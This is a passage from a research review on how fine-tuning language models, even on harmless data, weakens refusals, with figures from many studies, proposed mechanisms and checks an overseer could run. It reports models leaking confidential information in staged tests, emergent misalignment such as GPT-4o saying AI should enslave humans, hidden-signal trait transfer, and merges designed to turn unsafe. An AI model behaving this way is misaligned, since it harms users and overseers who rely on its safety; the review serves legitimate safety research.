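An agent can do harm directly, so a refusal matters more than in a chat. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained models on harmless examples of web browsing and of writing code, then counted how many harmful tasks in each domain the models completed and how many they refused. After the web training, Llama-3.1-8B completed 61.9% of the harmful web tasks, up from 23.8%.

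Part of this increase is a gain in skill. Llama completed 2.4% of a set of harmless web tasks before training and 22.4% afterwards. Qwen2.5-7B shows the problem more clearly. After training, it completed 57.1% of the harmful web tasks, up from 14.3%, but it also refused 12.7% of them, up from 3.2%. Before training, it had failed at more than 80% of these tasks without refusing them, so it had been safe mostly because it lacked the skill to complete them.

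The code results are better evidence that the training removed safety behaviour. All five models that Hahm and colleagues tested on code refused fewer harmful tasks after fine-tuning. Gemini-2.0-flash's refusal rate fell from 19.9% to 3.2%, while GPT-4o-mini's fell only from 40.1% to 37.0%. The harmful tasks an agent completes matter to an owner deciding whether to release it, whatever the cause. But adding examples of refusals to the training data would make more sense for Gemini, which lost most of its refusals, than for an agent that hardly refused in the first place and needs safety training it never had.

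In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) tested how an agent behaves when nobody asks it to do harm. In Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment tests, a model works through a staged situation in which it could leak confidential information or blackmail someone. The original Llama 3.3 70B leaked information in 4.6% of 1,000 runs. After LoRA training on ToolACE, a public dataset of tool use, it did so in 7.3%. After training on about 1,000 harmless tool-use records that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote, the rate was 15.5%.

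Blackmail didn't increase with either dataset, and scheming stayed at 0% in a separate set of tests. Dixit ran the leaking test with a single prompt, so the result may depend on details of that one situation.

The table gives the main results for newer models fine-tuned on harmless data. The figures are percentages, except the two harmfulness scores.

| Source | Model | Training data | What the test measured | Before | After |
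|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 Alpaca examples, all weights | Attack success rate | 6.2 | 75.4 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 Alpaca examples, LoRA | Attack success rate | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | Attack success rate | 6.2 | 44.8 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 100 Alpaca examples, all weights | Attack success rate | 7.3 | 63.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | Attack success rate | 7.3 | 9.1 |
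| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,000 ordinary examples, LoRA | Harmfulness score (1–5) | 1.01 | 1.13 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,000 designed examples, LoRA | Harmfulness score (1–5) | 1.01 | 2.82 |
| Hahm and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Web browsing | Harmful web tasks completed | 23.8 | 61.9 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | Web browsing | Harmful web tasks completed | 14.3 | 57.1 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | Writing code | Harmful code tasks completed | 30.1 | 42.0 |
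| | Gemini-2.0-flash | Writing code | Harmful code tasks completed | 50.2 | 77.8 |
| Dixit | Llama 3.3 70B | Public tool-use data, LoRA | Leaks of confidential information | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | Tool-use records by Gemini, LoRA | Leaks of confidential information | 4.6 | 15.5 |

### Broad misalignment after narrow training

The third outcome is bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Nature, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. When asked for its philosophical views, the resulting model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, and it sometimes gave violent advice.

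This is emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that follows from training on one narrow task. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the study (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. The same happened with other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

Insecure code isn't harmless data, so this result doesn't belong with those in the table. The apparent purpose of the code also matters. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025), an earlier version of the work, found no broad misalignment when the training examples gave a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson on security. A training agent that collects code from the internet could pick up flawed programs without knowing it, but that doesn't mean ordinary mistakes in a large dataset would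 have this effect.

Harmful data also had broad effects on a model that processes images. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) used LoRA to train Gemma3-4B on racist answers to questions about photographs of faces. They asked it about unrelated subjects, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for misalignment. The model trained with LoRA at rank 128 averaged 70.7 on questions with images and 41.2 on text-only questions. The original model scored 1.4 on the image questions.

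The gap was even more striking at rank 8, which trains far fewer numbers. There the model scored 39.1 with images but only 1.2 with text, so a text-only test would have found almost nothing wrong with it. These scores make the model look somewhat worse than it typically is, because Gulati and Raval counted only the worst of three answers to each question. Although the paper's title mentions "agents", they tested answers to questions, not actions.

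### Safety training that survived

The best counterevidence is *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026), which found that most of agents' safe behaviour survived helpfulness training. Plaut had expected the training to destroy it.

Plaut used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the agent's tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and overwrote an existing order, when the safe course was to ask the user. Another model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

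Four open models of between 7 and 14 billion weights scored only between about 1.4 and 1.7 for safety. They had little safe behaviour to lose on these tasks, so Plaut added some. He first trained them to prefer safer attempts and then trained them again to prefer more helpful ones, using direct preference optimisation with LoRA both times. He measured how much of the gain survived as

persistence = (S₁₂ − S₂) / (S₁ − S₂)

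S₁ is the safety score after safety training alone, S₂ the score after helpfulness training alone, and S₁₂ the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. If S₁ = 2.7, S₂ = 1.2 and S₁₂ = 2.46, the persistence would be (2.46 − 1.2)/(2.7 − 1.2), or 84%. A value of 0 would mean that helpfulness training had removed the effect of safety training.

The actual average was also 84%, at both training strengths Plaut tried. Individual models ranged from 64% to 105%, and values above 100% are probably noise. When he reversed the order, the models lost almost all of the helpfulness gain during safety training, so the effects of whichever training comes first don't always persist.

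Plaut repeated the experiment with three random divisions of the tasks, tested each model only on tasks it had not trained on, and scored it with a different judge from the one used for its training data. The result is enough to reject the idea that later training for helpfulness always erases safety.

Plaut's result is weaker evidence that a developer's own safety training will survive. He tested behaviour that he had just trained in, on the same kind of tasks as in the second stage. The helpfulness training also did not push strongly towards risk, because helpfulness and safety were almost uncorrelated in the attempts he used to build the training data. He has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. He describes the work as a new line of analysis, not a contradiction of the chat studies.

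### Why do the results differ?

How much safety a model loses depends a good deal on the training method. Guo and colleagues compared two methods using the same model, examples and test. The attack success rate was 75.4% with full fine-tuning and 2.4% with LoRA, though the learning rate and batch size also differed. Wang and Plaut each used LoRA and found that ordinary training did limited damage.

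But LoRA doesn't guarantee that a model stays safe, as Dixit's leaks and the 44.8% after 5,000 examples show. The amount of training probably matters too. Wang and colleagues trained for 300 steps with four examples each, or about 1,200 examples counting repeats. In the larger runs by Guo and colleagues, the model processed 25,000.

It is harder to say how much depends on the model. The He and Guo studies both trained on 100 random Alpaca examples with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes. The measured rate of harmful answers was 13.0% for Llama-2 in the He study and 75.4% for Llama-3.1 in the Guo study. However, the He study counted only answers with the highest harmfulness score, whereas the Guo study counted every answer that the judge considered unsafe, so the gap doesn't establish that the newer model is more fragile. A cleaner comparison is between the two models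 in the Guo study after LoRA training on 5,000 examples, where Llama reached 44.8% and Qwen 9.1%.

Choosing less damaging data helps, but not enough to rely on. Guo et al. used one of He et al.'s ranking methods to select the 100 least damaging Alpaca examples. Full fine-tuning on them still brought Llama to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. He et al. had reported 3.8% on Llama-2 for the examples at the bottom of the ranking.

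Removing harmful content from data may not make it harmless. Dixit had Gemini write tool-use records that included harmful actions, such as ending another agent's process, and then had it remove those actions. A model trained on the cleaned records leaked information in 24.6% of runs, compared with 24.9% for the uncleaned ones. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training on number sequences from a misaligned model could pass on its misalignment, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Agents that run fine-tuning jobs often have a larger model write or label their data, so the source of an example may matter as much as its content.

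Whether fine-tuning appears to make a model less safe depends at least as much on how safety is measured as on the data. Wang and colleagues report one model that gave no refusal phrase in 96% of its answers to harmful requests, yet had an average harmfulness score of only 1.90 out of 5. Judged by refusals, its safety is nearly gone, but judged by harmfulness, many of its answers contain little real help. One unsafe behavior can also increase without another, as in Dixit's study, where leaks increased but scheming did not.

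Plaut's study differs from the 2023 experiments in all of these respects, so we can't tell from the 84% which one is responsible. In particular, asking about a missing dose is a different skill from refusing to write malware, and training might well preserve one and damage the other. A direct test would apply Plaut's helpfulness training to a model that already refuses harmful requests and count its refusals before and after.

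### How often do training agents cause such losses?

None of these studies measures how often agents make a model less safe by fine-tuning it on harmless data. In each of them, researchers set up the training and looked for a change in safety. Agents did the training in PostTrainBench and Irregular's experiment, but neither gives a rate.

The results above don't transfer directly to agents, which make choices that the researchers held fixed. An agent finds its own data, tries several settings, and keeps the version with the best score on its task. This selection would make safety losses more common if the best-scoring versions tend to be those that changed most, but it could make them rarer if short LoRA runs usually score best. Small models give some reason for concern, because agents following Hugging Face's instructions train all the weights of models below a certain size, and full training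 did far more damage in Guo's comparison. But Guo's smallest model had 7 billion weights, so the result may not hold for a model a tenth as large.

The effect of repeated training is also uncertain. Most of these experiments trained a model only once, but an agent that maintains an application might retrain the same model every week. Small losses in safety could add up, or later rounds could do little further damage.

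The models are also less advanced than current ones. The largest open model in the table has 70 billion weights, and the closed ones, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-flash, are several generations old. Guo and colleagues tested mainly in English and did not test models whose safety training used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method at the large labs.

To estimate how often safety regressions occur, researchers would have to give many agents ordinary requests from real companies, have each agent start from an approved model that refuses harmful requests, and test every model the agents would have released. The estimate would be the share of those models with a safety regression.

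## Why does harmless training weaken safety behaviour?

Researchers have several explanations, and no single one fits all the results. Part of the reason is that fine-tuning lowers a model's error on the new examples, and if these contain no harmful requests, nothing in the training corrects a model that stops refusing them. But Guo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B lost most of its refusals after 100 examples while keeping nearly all its general knowledge, and this explanation doesn't account for the difference.

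### What one training step does to safety

The safety loss, L_safe, is the model's average error in predicting proper refusals to a set of harmful requests. It is low when the model assigns high probability to those refusals. An ordinary fine-tuning run doesn't compute this loss, but every step can change it.

A step moves the weights from θ to θ − ηg, where g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and η is the learning rate. For a small step, we can estimate the new safety loss from its slope and curvature at the starting point (a second-order Taylor expansion):

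L_safe(θ − ηg) ≈ L_safe(θ) − η∇L_safe·g + ½η²gᵀHg

Subtracting L_safe(θ) leaves the change:

change ≈ −η∇L_safe·g + ½η²gᵀHg

The product ∇L_safe·g is positive when the new examples and the refusals push the weights in similar directions, in which case the step tends to improve safety. It is negative when they conflict and zero when the directions are at right angles. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the safety loss, and gᵀHg measures how sharply that loss curves along the step.

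In a model with billions of weights, two random directions are almost always close to right angles, so one might expect a maths dataset to leave refusals alone. A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows why that isn't enough. Suppose that

L_safe = 50a² + ½(b − 1)²

and that training starts at a = b = 0, where the safety loss is 0.5 and its gradient is (0, −1). If the fine-tuning gradient is g = (2, 0), then ∇L_safe·g = 0 and the first term vanishes. The Hessian has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so gᵀHg = 2 × 100 × 2 = 400. With a learning rate of 0.01, the change is

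½ × 0.01² × 400 = 0.02

The safety loss rises from 0.50 to 0.52. If the curvature along a were 1 instead of 100, it would rise by only 0.0002. With the curvature at 100, ten identical steps bring a to −0.2 and the safety loss to 2.5, a rise 100 times as large as that of the first step. The rise is more than ten times as large because the first term is zero only at the start, and once a has moved, the safety loss slopes upwards in that direction.

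Safety can suffer even if the first step avoids the sharply curved directions altogether. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, point out that g itself changes during training, because the fine-tuning loss is curved too. After training for a short time t, the weights have moved by approximately

−tg + ½t²(∇g)g

If the second part points towards the sensitive directions, the drift into them grows with t². The safety loss grows with the square of that drift, so early in training it rises at least in proportion to t⁴. Doubling the training time would then multiply the safety loss by 16, which might look like a sudden collapse.

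Springer and colleagues call this outcome inevitable, but their proof applies only to models that meet three conditions. Their experiments confirmed the first condition, that a few directions account for most of the curvature. They did not measure whether fine-tuning bends towards those directions, because doing so requires too much computation for models of this size.

They did test a simpler measure, the overlap between a finished weight change and the sensitive directions. After full fine-tuning, the overlap was higher for harmful data and bad medical or financial advice than for ordinary data. However, it did not clearly identify 100 harmless Alpaca examples chosen with He's method, even though training on them had raised Llama-3.2-3B's harmfulness score from 1.11 to 3.70. A company would most want to catch cases like this. With LoRA, overlap and harmfulness showed no clear relationship.

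### Similarity between the new data and the safety data

New data can do damage most directly through a conflict in the first term. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), a paper on scoring individual training examples, lists a related explanation from Hsiung and colleagues (2025), that similarity between the fine-tuning data and the safety data can override safety training. Under the formula above, fine-tuning data that pushes the weights the same way as the safety data would help, so the damage presumably comes from examples that use the same parts of the model as the refusals but have helpful answers.

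He and colleagues' ranking of harmless examples supports a version of this idea, but Llama-3.1-8B became unsafe even after training on the examples ranked least damaging. Guo and colleagues also tried a second way of finding examples with little conflict. In one version of the model, training on those examples did more damage than training on random ones, with an attack success rate of 70.6% against 63.4%.

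So the damage can occur without conflict. Two possible reasons are the curvature term and the fact that a ranking made before training can't reflect how the gradients change later.

### The first few words of the answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests. The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests. Making it start with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut this to 2.1%, so a model can look safe after learning little more than an opening phrase.

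They also compared the safety-trained and base models one token at a time, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the two models give to token v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. When both models were given the text of a harmful answer, their probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases.

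This shallowness is a natural result of the training. People who write example refusals don't start with half a harmful answer and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

If safety depends heavily on the opening tokens of a response, limiting changes to them during fine-tuning should preserve it. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise chat conversations, which raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they added a penalty for changing the first five tokens, the rate rose to only 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. This is the best causal evidence for any of the explanations, because the experiment changed the supposed cause while keeping the training data the same. However, the same training without the penalty barely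 affected Gemma-1.1-7B, and the early-token explanation doesn't account for the difference between the two models.

Safety training can go deeper than this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens at each position. Between tokens 20 and 100, a staged form of preference training suppressed them 2.7 times as strongly as the standard form. The resulting models were also better at resisting attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer.

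### From recognising harm to refusing

Guo and colleagues studied what happens inside a model before it produces its first token. They think that models form internal representations of harmful content during pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, and that safety training connects these representations to refusals. In their view, harmless fine-tuning breaks this connection, which they call safety routing, but leaves the representations largely intact.

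A language model processes text in layers, and researchers can convert the output of any layer into scores for the next token. Guo and colleagues used these scores to calculate a refusal margin:

margin = highest score of a refusal token − highest score of a compliance token

In a Llama model with extra safety training, the refusal score exceeded the compliance score near the final layer. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but it no longer determined the answer because the compliance score rose earlier and stayed higher.

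In another experiment, copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. This doesn't prove that the fault is in the final layer. That layer's output already contains nearly everything the model uses to choose the next token, so copying it should transfer almost the whole difference wherever the fault began. Copying earlier layers had less effect, which is more informative because it suggests that much of the change happens in later layers.

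The curvature of the safety loss in part of the final layer also rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for the loss on a science test in a comparable experiment. This fits the second term of the formula. But Guo and colleagues estimated curvature from the gradients of refusals, and these gradients tend to grow when refusals become less probable. The increase may therefore be partly a result of the loss of safety.

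Starting the fine-tuned model's answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. Guo and colleagues see this as evidence that the model's safety knowledge survived fine-tuning. We are less sure, because a similar phrase worked almost as well on Qi's base models, which had no safety training.

### Does safety have its own part of the model?

If safety depended on a small and separate set of weights, an overseer could watch or lock them. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for such a set in two Llama-2 chat models. They estimated how important each weight was for refusals and for ordinary tasks, then selected those that mattered only for refusals. Setting the selected weights to zero, fewer than 3% of the total, raised the attack success rate from 0 to over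 90%. Average accuracy on six ordinary tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%.

Locking the safety-critical weights did not reliably preserve the model's refusals, however. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight model on Alpaca with and without these weights locked. With ten training examples, locking the most weights reduced the share of harmful requests answered without a refusal phrase from 53% to 23%. With 100 examples, it reduced the share only from 94% to 89%. They suggest that training creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. A monitor that checked only the locked weights would have detected no change, even after training on 100 examples had removed most of the model's refusals.

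Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute that safety is separable at all. A subspace is a set of directions in which the weights can move. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and treated the main directions of the difference as the candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on maths problems or harmful answers.

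The same share of the maths update and the harmful update lay in the candidate subspace. Keeping only that part made both kinds of training more effective than keeping an equally large random part. When Ponkshe and colleagues trained models on a mixture of the two and removed the candidate directions from the resulting update, the models became both less harmful and worse at maths. Any training appears to have a large effect in these directions.

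The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. When Wei and colleagues removed the individual weights most relevant to safety, without sparing those needed for other tasks, accuracy fell to about 35%, which also points to a large overlap between safety and general ability. Safety can depend heavily on a few directions that other skills use too. Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear subspaces, so they haven't ruled out every kind of separation, but they give good reason to doubt defences that filter a "safety part" out of each update.

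Their result also casts doubt on the assumption in Springer's theory that ordinary fine-tuning starts out almost at right angles to the sensitive directions. If maths and safety share directions, the first term of the formula may matter from the first training step.

### A pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare a model to springs joined end to end. Pulling on them stretches the weak spring more than the stiff one. In the comparison, the stiff spring is the enormous pretraining dataset and the weak one is the much smaller safety dataset. For each dataset i, they derive

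|Dᵢ| × ΔDᵢ ≈ constant

|Dᵢ| is the size of the dataset, and ΔDᵢ is how far further training moves the model away from it, measured as a divergence. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the model would move 10,000 times further from its safety training. Ji and colleagues call this tendency elasticity. The derivation treats the model as if it had trained on all the datasets together, whereas real fine-tuning comes last.

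In one experiment, models were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe examples lost their safety faster at first, then more slowly. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

But this second stage used unsafe data, so it doesn't show that harmless data has the same effect. Guo's results give some reason to doubt that it does. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, Llama had an attack success rate of 59.6% if it had first trained on 10,000 extra safety examples, and 85.7% if it had first trained on 256. Qwen showed a smaller difference in the same direction. The two safety datasets also differed in content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of safety training, but more of it does not always leave a model less safe after later fine-tuning.

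### Why do some safety behaviours last?

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) suggests that standard refusals are fragile because they are very different from the rest of what a model writes. About half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for ordinary requests appeared in about 1% of answers.

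When Zhang and colleagues trained a model to give one fixed refusal, it learned this as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, within about 100 steps. Both also required large changes, with gradient sizes of 58.6 for the refusal and 54.4 for an arbitrary string, compared with 7.3 for answers that explained what was wrong with the particular request. These explanations were both longer and more natural, and the gradients alone don't show how much each difference mattered.

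They then gave three base models safety training with different example answers, followed by 10,000 harmless examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer at each stage.

| Model | Example answers in safety training | After safety training (%) | After harmless training (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusals | 49.3 | 74.8 | 26 |
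| | An existing chat model's usual answers | 46.5 | 63.8 | 17 |
| | Explanations specific to the request | 28.8 | 58.7 | 30 |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed refusals | 23.9 | 86.5 | 63 |
| | An existing chat model's usual answers | 18.3 | 73.2 | 55 |
| | Explanations specific to the request | 10.5 | 70.1 | 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed refusals | 41.9 | 79.8 | 38 |
| | An existing chat model's usual answers | 37.7 | 68.7 | 31 |
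| | Explanations specific to the request | 35.1 | 60.6 | 26 |

The models that had learned specific explanations ended up safest in all three cases. But they had the smallest rise in unsafe behaviour only on Llama-3-8B, and on Qwen2.5-7B the rise was larger than with fixed refusals. Much of the benefit came from starting out safer, and every model still became much less safe.

This might help explain why so much safe behaviour survived in Plaut's experiment, though nobody has tested this directly. An agent that asks for a missing dose is responding to the details of a task, so its reply is more like a specific explanation than a stock refusal.

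### What could an overseer measure?

Each explanation suggests a check that an overseer could run before training or on a saved checkpoint, but few of these checks have been properly tested as warnings of lost safety.

| Explanation | Possible measurement | When | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar or conflicting data | Similarity of the new examples' gradients to those of harmful examples | Before | Predicts relative damage in some tests, but the "safest" examples still did serious harm (Guo and colleagues) |
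| Curvature | How strongly fine-tuning bends towards sensitive directions | Before | Proposed but not tested (Springer and colleagues) |
| | Overlap of the weight change with those directions | During | Mixed results with full fine-tuning, no clear relationship with LoRA (Springer and colleagues) |
| Shallow safety training | Change from the reference model in the first few tokens of answers to harmful requests | During | Large early changes in harmful training; no test as an alarm (Qi and colleagues) |
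| Few critical weights | Movement of those weights | During | Poor guide, because safety fell even when they were fixed (Wei and colleagues) |
| Separate safety subspace | Share of the update inside it | During | Did not distinguish maths from harmful training (Ponkshe and colleagues) |
| Elasticity | Whether answers to harmful requests move back towards the base model's | During | Rebound tested with unsafe data, not harmless data (Ji and colleagues) |
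| Broken routing | Refusal margin on harmful requests | During | Changed after harmless training; no test as an early warning (Guo and colleagues) |
| Unnatural refusals | Perplexity of safety answers under the original model | Before | Moderate correlation with lost safety within each setting, weak across settings (Zhang and colleagues) |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity of 3 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Its correlation with the later rise in harmfulness was 0.49 to 0.67 within each combination of model and dataset, but only 0.28 when Zhang and colleagues pooled the results. Perplexity may help a developer choose between ways of safety-training one model, but it's a poor basis for comparing different models.

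The refusal margin and the change in the first tokens look most practical for a company that runs its own training. An overseer could calculate either from the first few tokens of each answer, without generating full responses or using another model to judge them. A falling margin would be a good reason to stop a run and test the checkpoint properly, but a stable one would be much less informative, especially for agents. In Dixit's test, the model leaked confidential information even though there was no harmful request for it to refuse.

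## How do hyperparameters, merging and repair training change the risk?

Carefully chosen hyperparameters can considerably reduce how much safety a model loses in fine-tuning, and merging or further training can restore some of it. But an agent that chooses hyperparameters by task score has no reason to prefer the safer ones.

### Learning rate, batch size and number of passes

Kim, Kwak and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) that poor training settings cause much of the safety loss that earlier studies blamed on fine-tuning itself. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and varied the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the batch size (the number of examples averaged over before each weight update). They also varied gradient accumulation, which combines several batches before each update, so it works much like a larger batch.

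With ordinary settings, the trained model answered 16.0% of the harmful requests in AdvBench without a refusal phrase. With the best settings, it answered 4.6%, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions, rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. Low learning rates, large batches and more gradient accumulation were generally safer.

Kim and colleagues gave the slower settings extra passes over the data, and the resulting models stayed safer while reaching similar MT-Bench scores, which suggests they weren't safer just because they had learned less. The slower settings needed extra passes because larger batches mean fewer training steps. One pass over Dolly's roughly 14,400 examples takes 900 steps at a batch size of 16 but only 56 at 256. Extra passes don't necessarily make a model less safe. At a high learning rate, the attack success rate stayed high however long training lasted,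 but at a lower one it fell from 15.6% to 8.6% with longer training.

The 4.6% figure covers only plainly worded requests. On WildJailbreak, which disguises its harmful requests, the best-tuned Llama had an attack success rate of 48.9%, down from 57.5%. It also answered fewer harmless requests written in the same style (74.8%, down from 80.5%), so part of the improvement comes from refusing more requests of this style, whether or not they are harmful.

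### Are poor settings the whole cause?

Controlling the hyperparameters probably isn't enough to control the risk, because the data matters even when the settings stay the same. Wang and colleagues took 100 Alpaca examples and reworded each request in four ways that the original model was increasingly inclined to refuse. They kept the same harmless answers and the same training budget for every version. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average harmfulness score after training was 1.00 with the original wording, 1.07 with the mildest rewording and 2.03 with the strongest.

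Kim's own results are consistent with this. Training on ORCA, another public instruction dataset, produced attack success rates of 0% with 15,000 examples and 0.2% with 50,000. The settings seem to matter most when the data is the kind that does damage.

Adjusting hyperparameters doesn't always prevent a loss of safety. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make small models more resistant to jailbreaks in several languages, which instead made them less resistant. Neither changing the learning rate nor varying the training from one to five passes produced a net gain in safety, and the loss remained when all the weights were trainable.

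*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how well a fine-tuned model can do at both its task and safety. These limits are compatible with Kim's results, because a badly tuned run may fall well short of them and leave room to improve both.

### LoRA or full training?

Guo and colleagues found LoRA much safer than full training on 100 examples. Kim also found LoRA safer on Dolly, with an attack success rate of 3.7%, compared with 16.0% for full training. But the rate for full training was only 4.6% with the best settings, so much of LoRA's advantage may come from the settings researchers used for each method.

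*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full training on models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe. When each method had a suitable learning rate, their accuracy was nearly equal, at 84.5% for LoRA and 84.1% for full training. Changing the learning rate had raised LoRA's accuracy by 1.9 points. The experiment measured a classifier's accuracy, not a chat model's refusals, but any comparison at a single learning rate could mislead in the same way.

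LoRA is not always safer. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports higher attack success rates with LoRA than with full training on Llama-3.1 8B.

In LoRA fine-tuning, the learning rate and the rank both affect the risk. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) varied them separately, using harmful training data. At rank 32, raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00005 increased the attack success rate from 1.3% to 67.5%. The increase might be smaller with benign data. *SPQR* (2025) also found that higher ranks did more damage, but in image generators fine-tuned on benign data.

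| Choice | Training | Riskier setting | Safer setting | Attack success rate, riskier → safer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined settings (Kim and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly | Ordinary | Best found | 16.0 → 4.6 |
| | Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca | Ordinary | Best found | 18.5 → 8.1 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B on Dolly | Ordinary | Best found | 63.5 → 13.3 |
| | Phi-3-3B on Dolly | Ordinary | Best found | 49.0 → 18.3 |
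| Weights trained (Kim and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly | All | LoRA | 16.0 → 3.7 |
| Learning rate (*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning*) | LoRA at rank 32, harmful data | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 67.5 → 1.3 |
| LoRA rank (*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning*) | Learning rate 0.00001, harmful data | 128 | 32 | 8.9 → 1.3 |

### Prompt template and quantization

A prompt template is the fixed text that software puts around every request, such as a system message and markers showing who is speaking. An agent can train a model with one template and serve it with another, as Gemini 3 Pro nearly did in PostTrainBench. None of the experiments above changed the template alone. Wang's rewordings suggest that the text around an answer can affect safety, but unlike a template, they varied from example to example.

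The evidence on quantization is also indirect. Kim and colleagues added random noise to a model's weights, and at a standard deviation of 0.004 its safety behaviour had disappeared while its MT-Bench score was falling only slowly. Rounding to evenly spaced values adds an error with a standard deviation of roughly

spacing / √12

If a group of weights ranged from −0.1 to 0.1, 4-bit storage would allow 16 values about 0.0133 apart, giving a rounding error of 0.0038. Using 8 bits would allow 256 values and reduce the error to 0.0002.

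The 4-bit figure is uncomfortably close to 0.004, which is a reason to test the quantized model separately. The calculation can't predict the result of that test, because rounding errors differ from random noise and good quantization methods choose the rounded values to limit the damage.

### Can safe models merge into an unsafe one?

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) found that when at least one model in a merge is already unsafe, popular merging methods pass on misalignment along with skills. They proposed generating safety examples and using them to decide how to combine the models.

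In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared adding a harmless maths skill to a chat model with adding an "uncensored" version, which had its refusals removed. They made 120 merged models from three chat models, using four merging methods at five strengths. Qwen2.5-7B carried out 20% of 400 harmful requests before merging and up to 61% after merging with the uncensored model. With the maths skill, the rate fell as low as 9%, although Ma and colleagues attribute most of this apparent improvement to how the judges scored copyright requests. Llama-3.1-8B followed the same pattern.

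Mistral-7B started at 48% and rose to between 51% and 65% with either skill. A model with weak safety training may therefore lose more of it in a harmless merge. The four merging methods gave nearly the same results, so the choice of models mattered much more than the method.

Safe models can be deliberately designed to become unsafe when merged. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that such models gave harmful responses up to 85.4% of the time after merging. The evidence that this happens by accident is weaker. Merging Qwen with a version trained on Alpaca raised the attack success rate from 20% to 28%, a moderate loss of safety.

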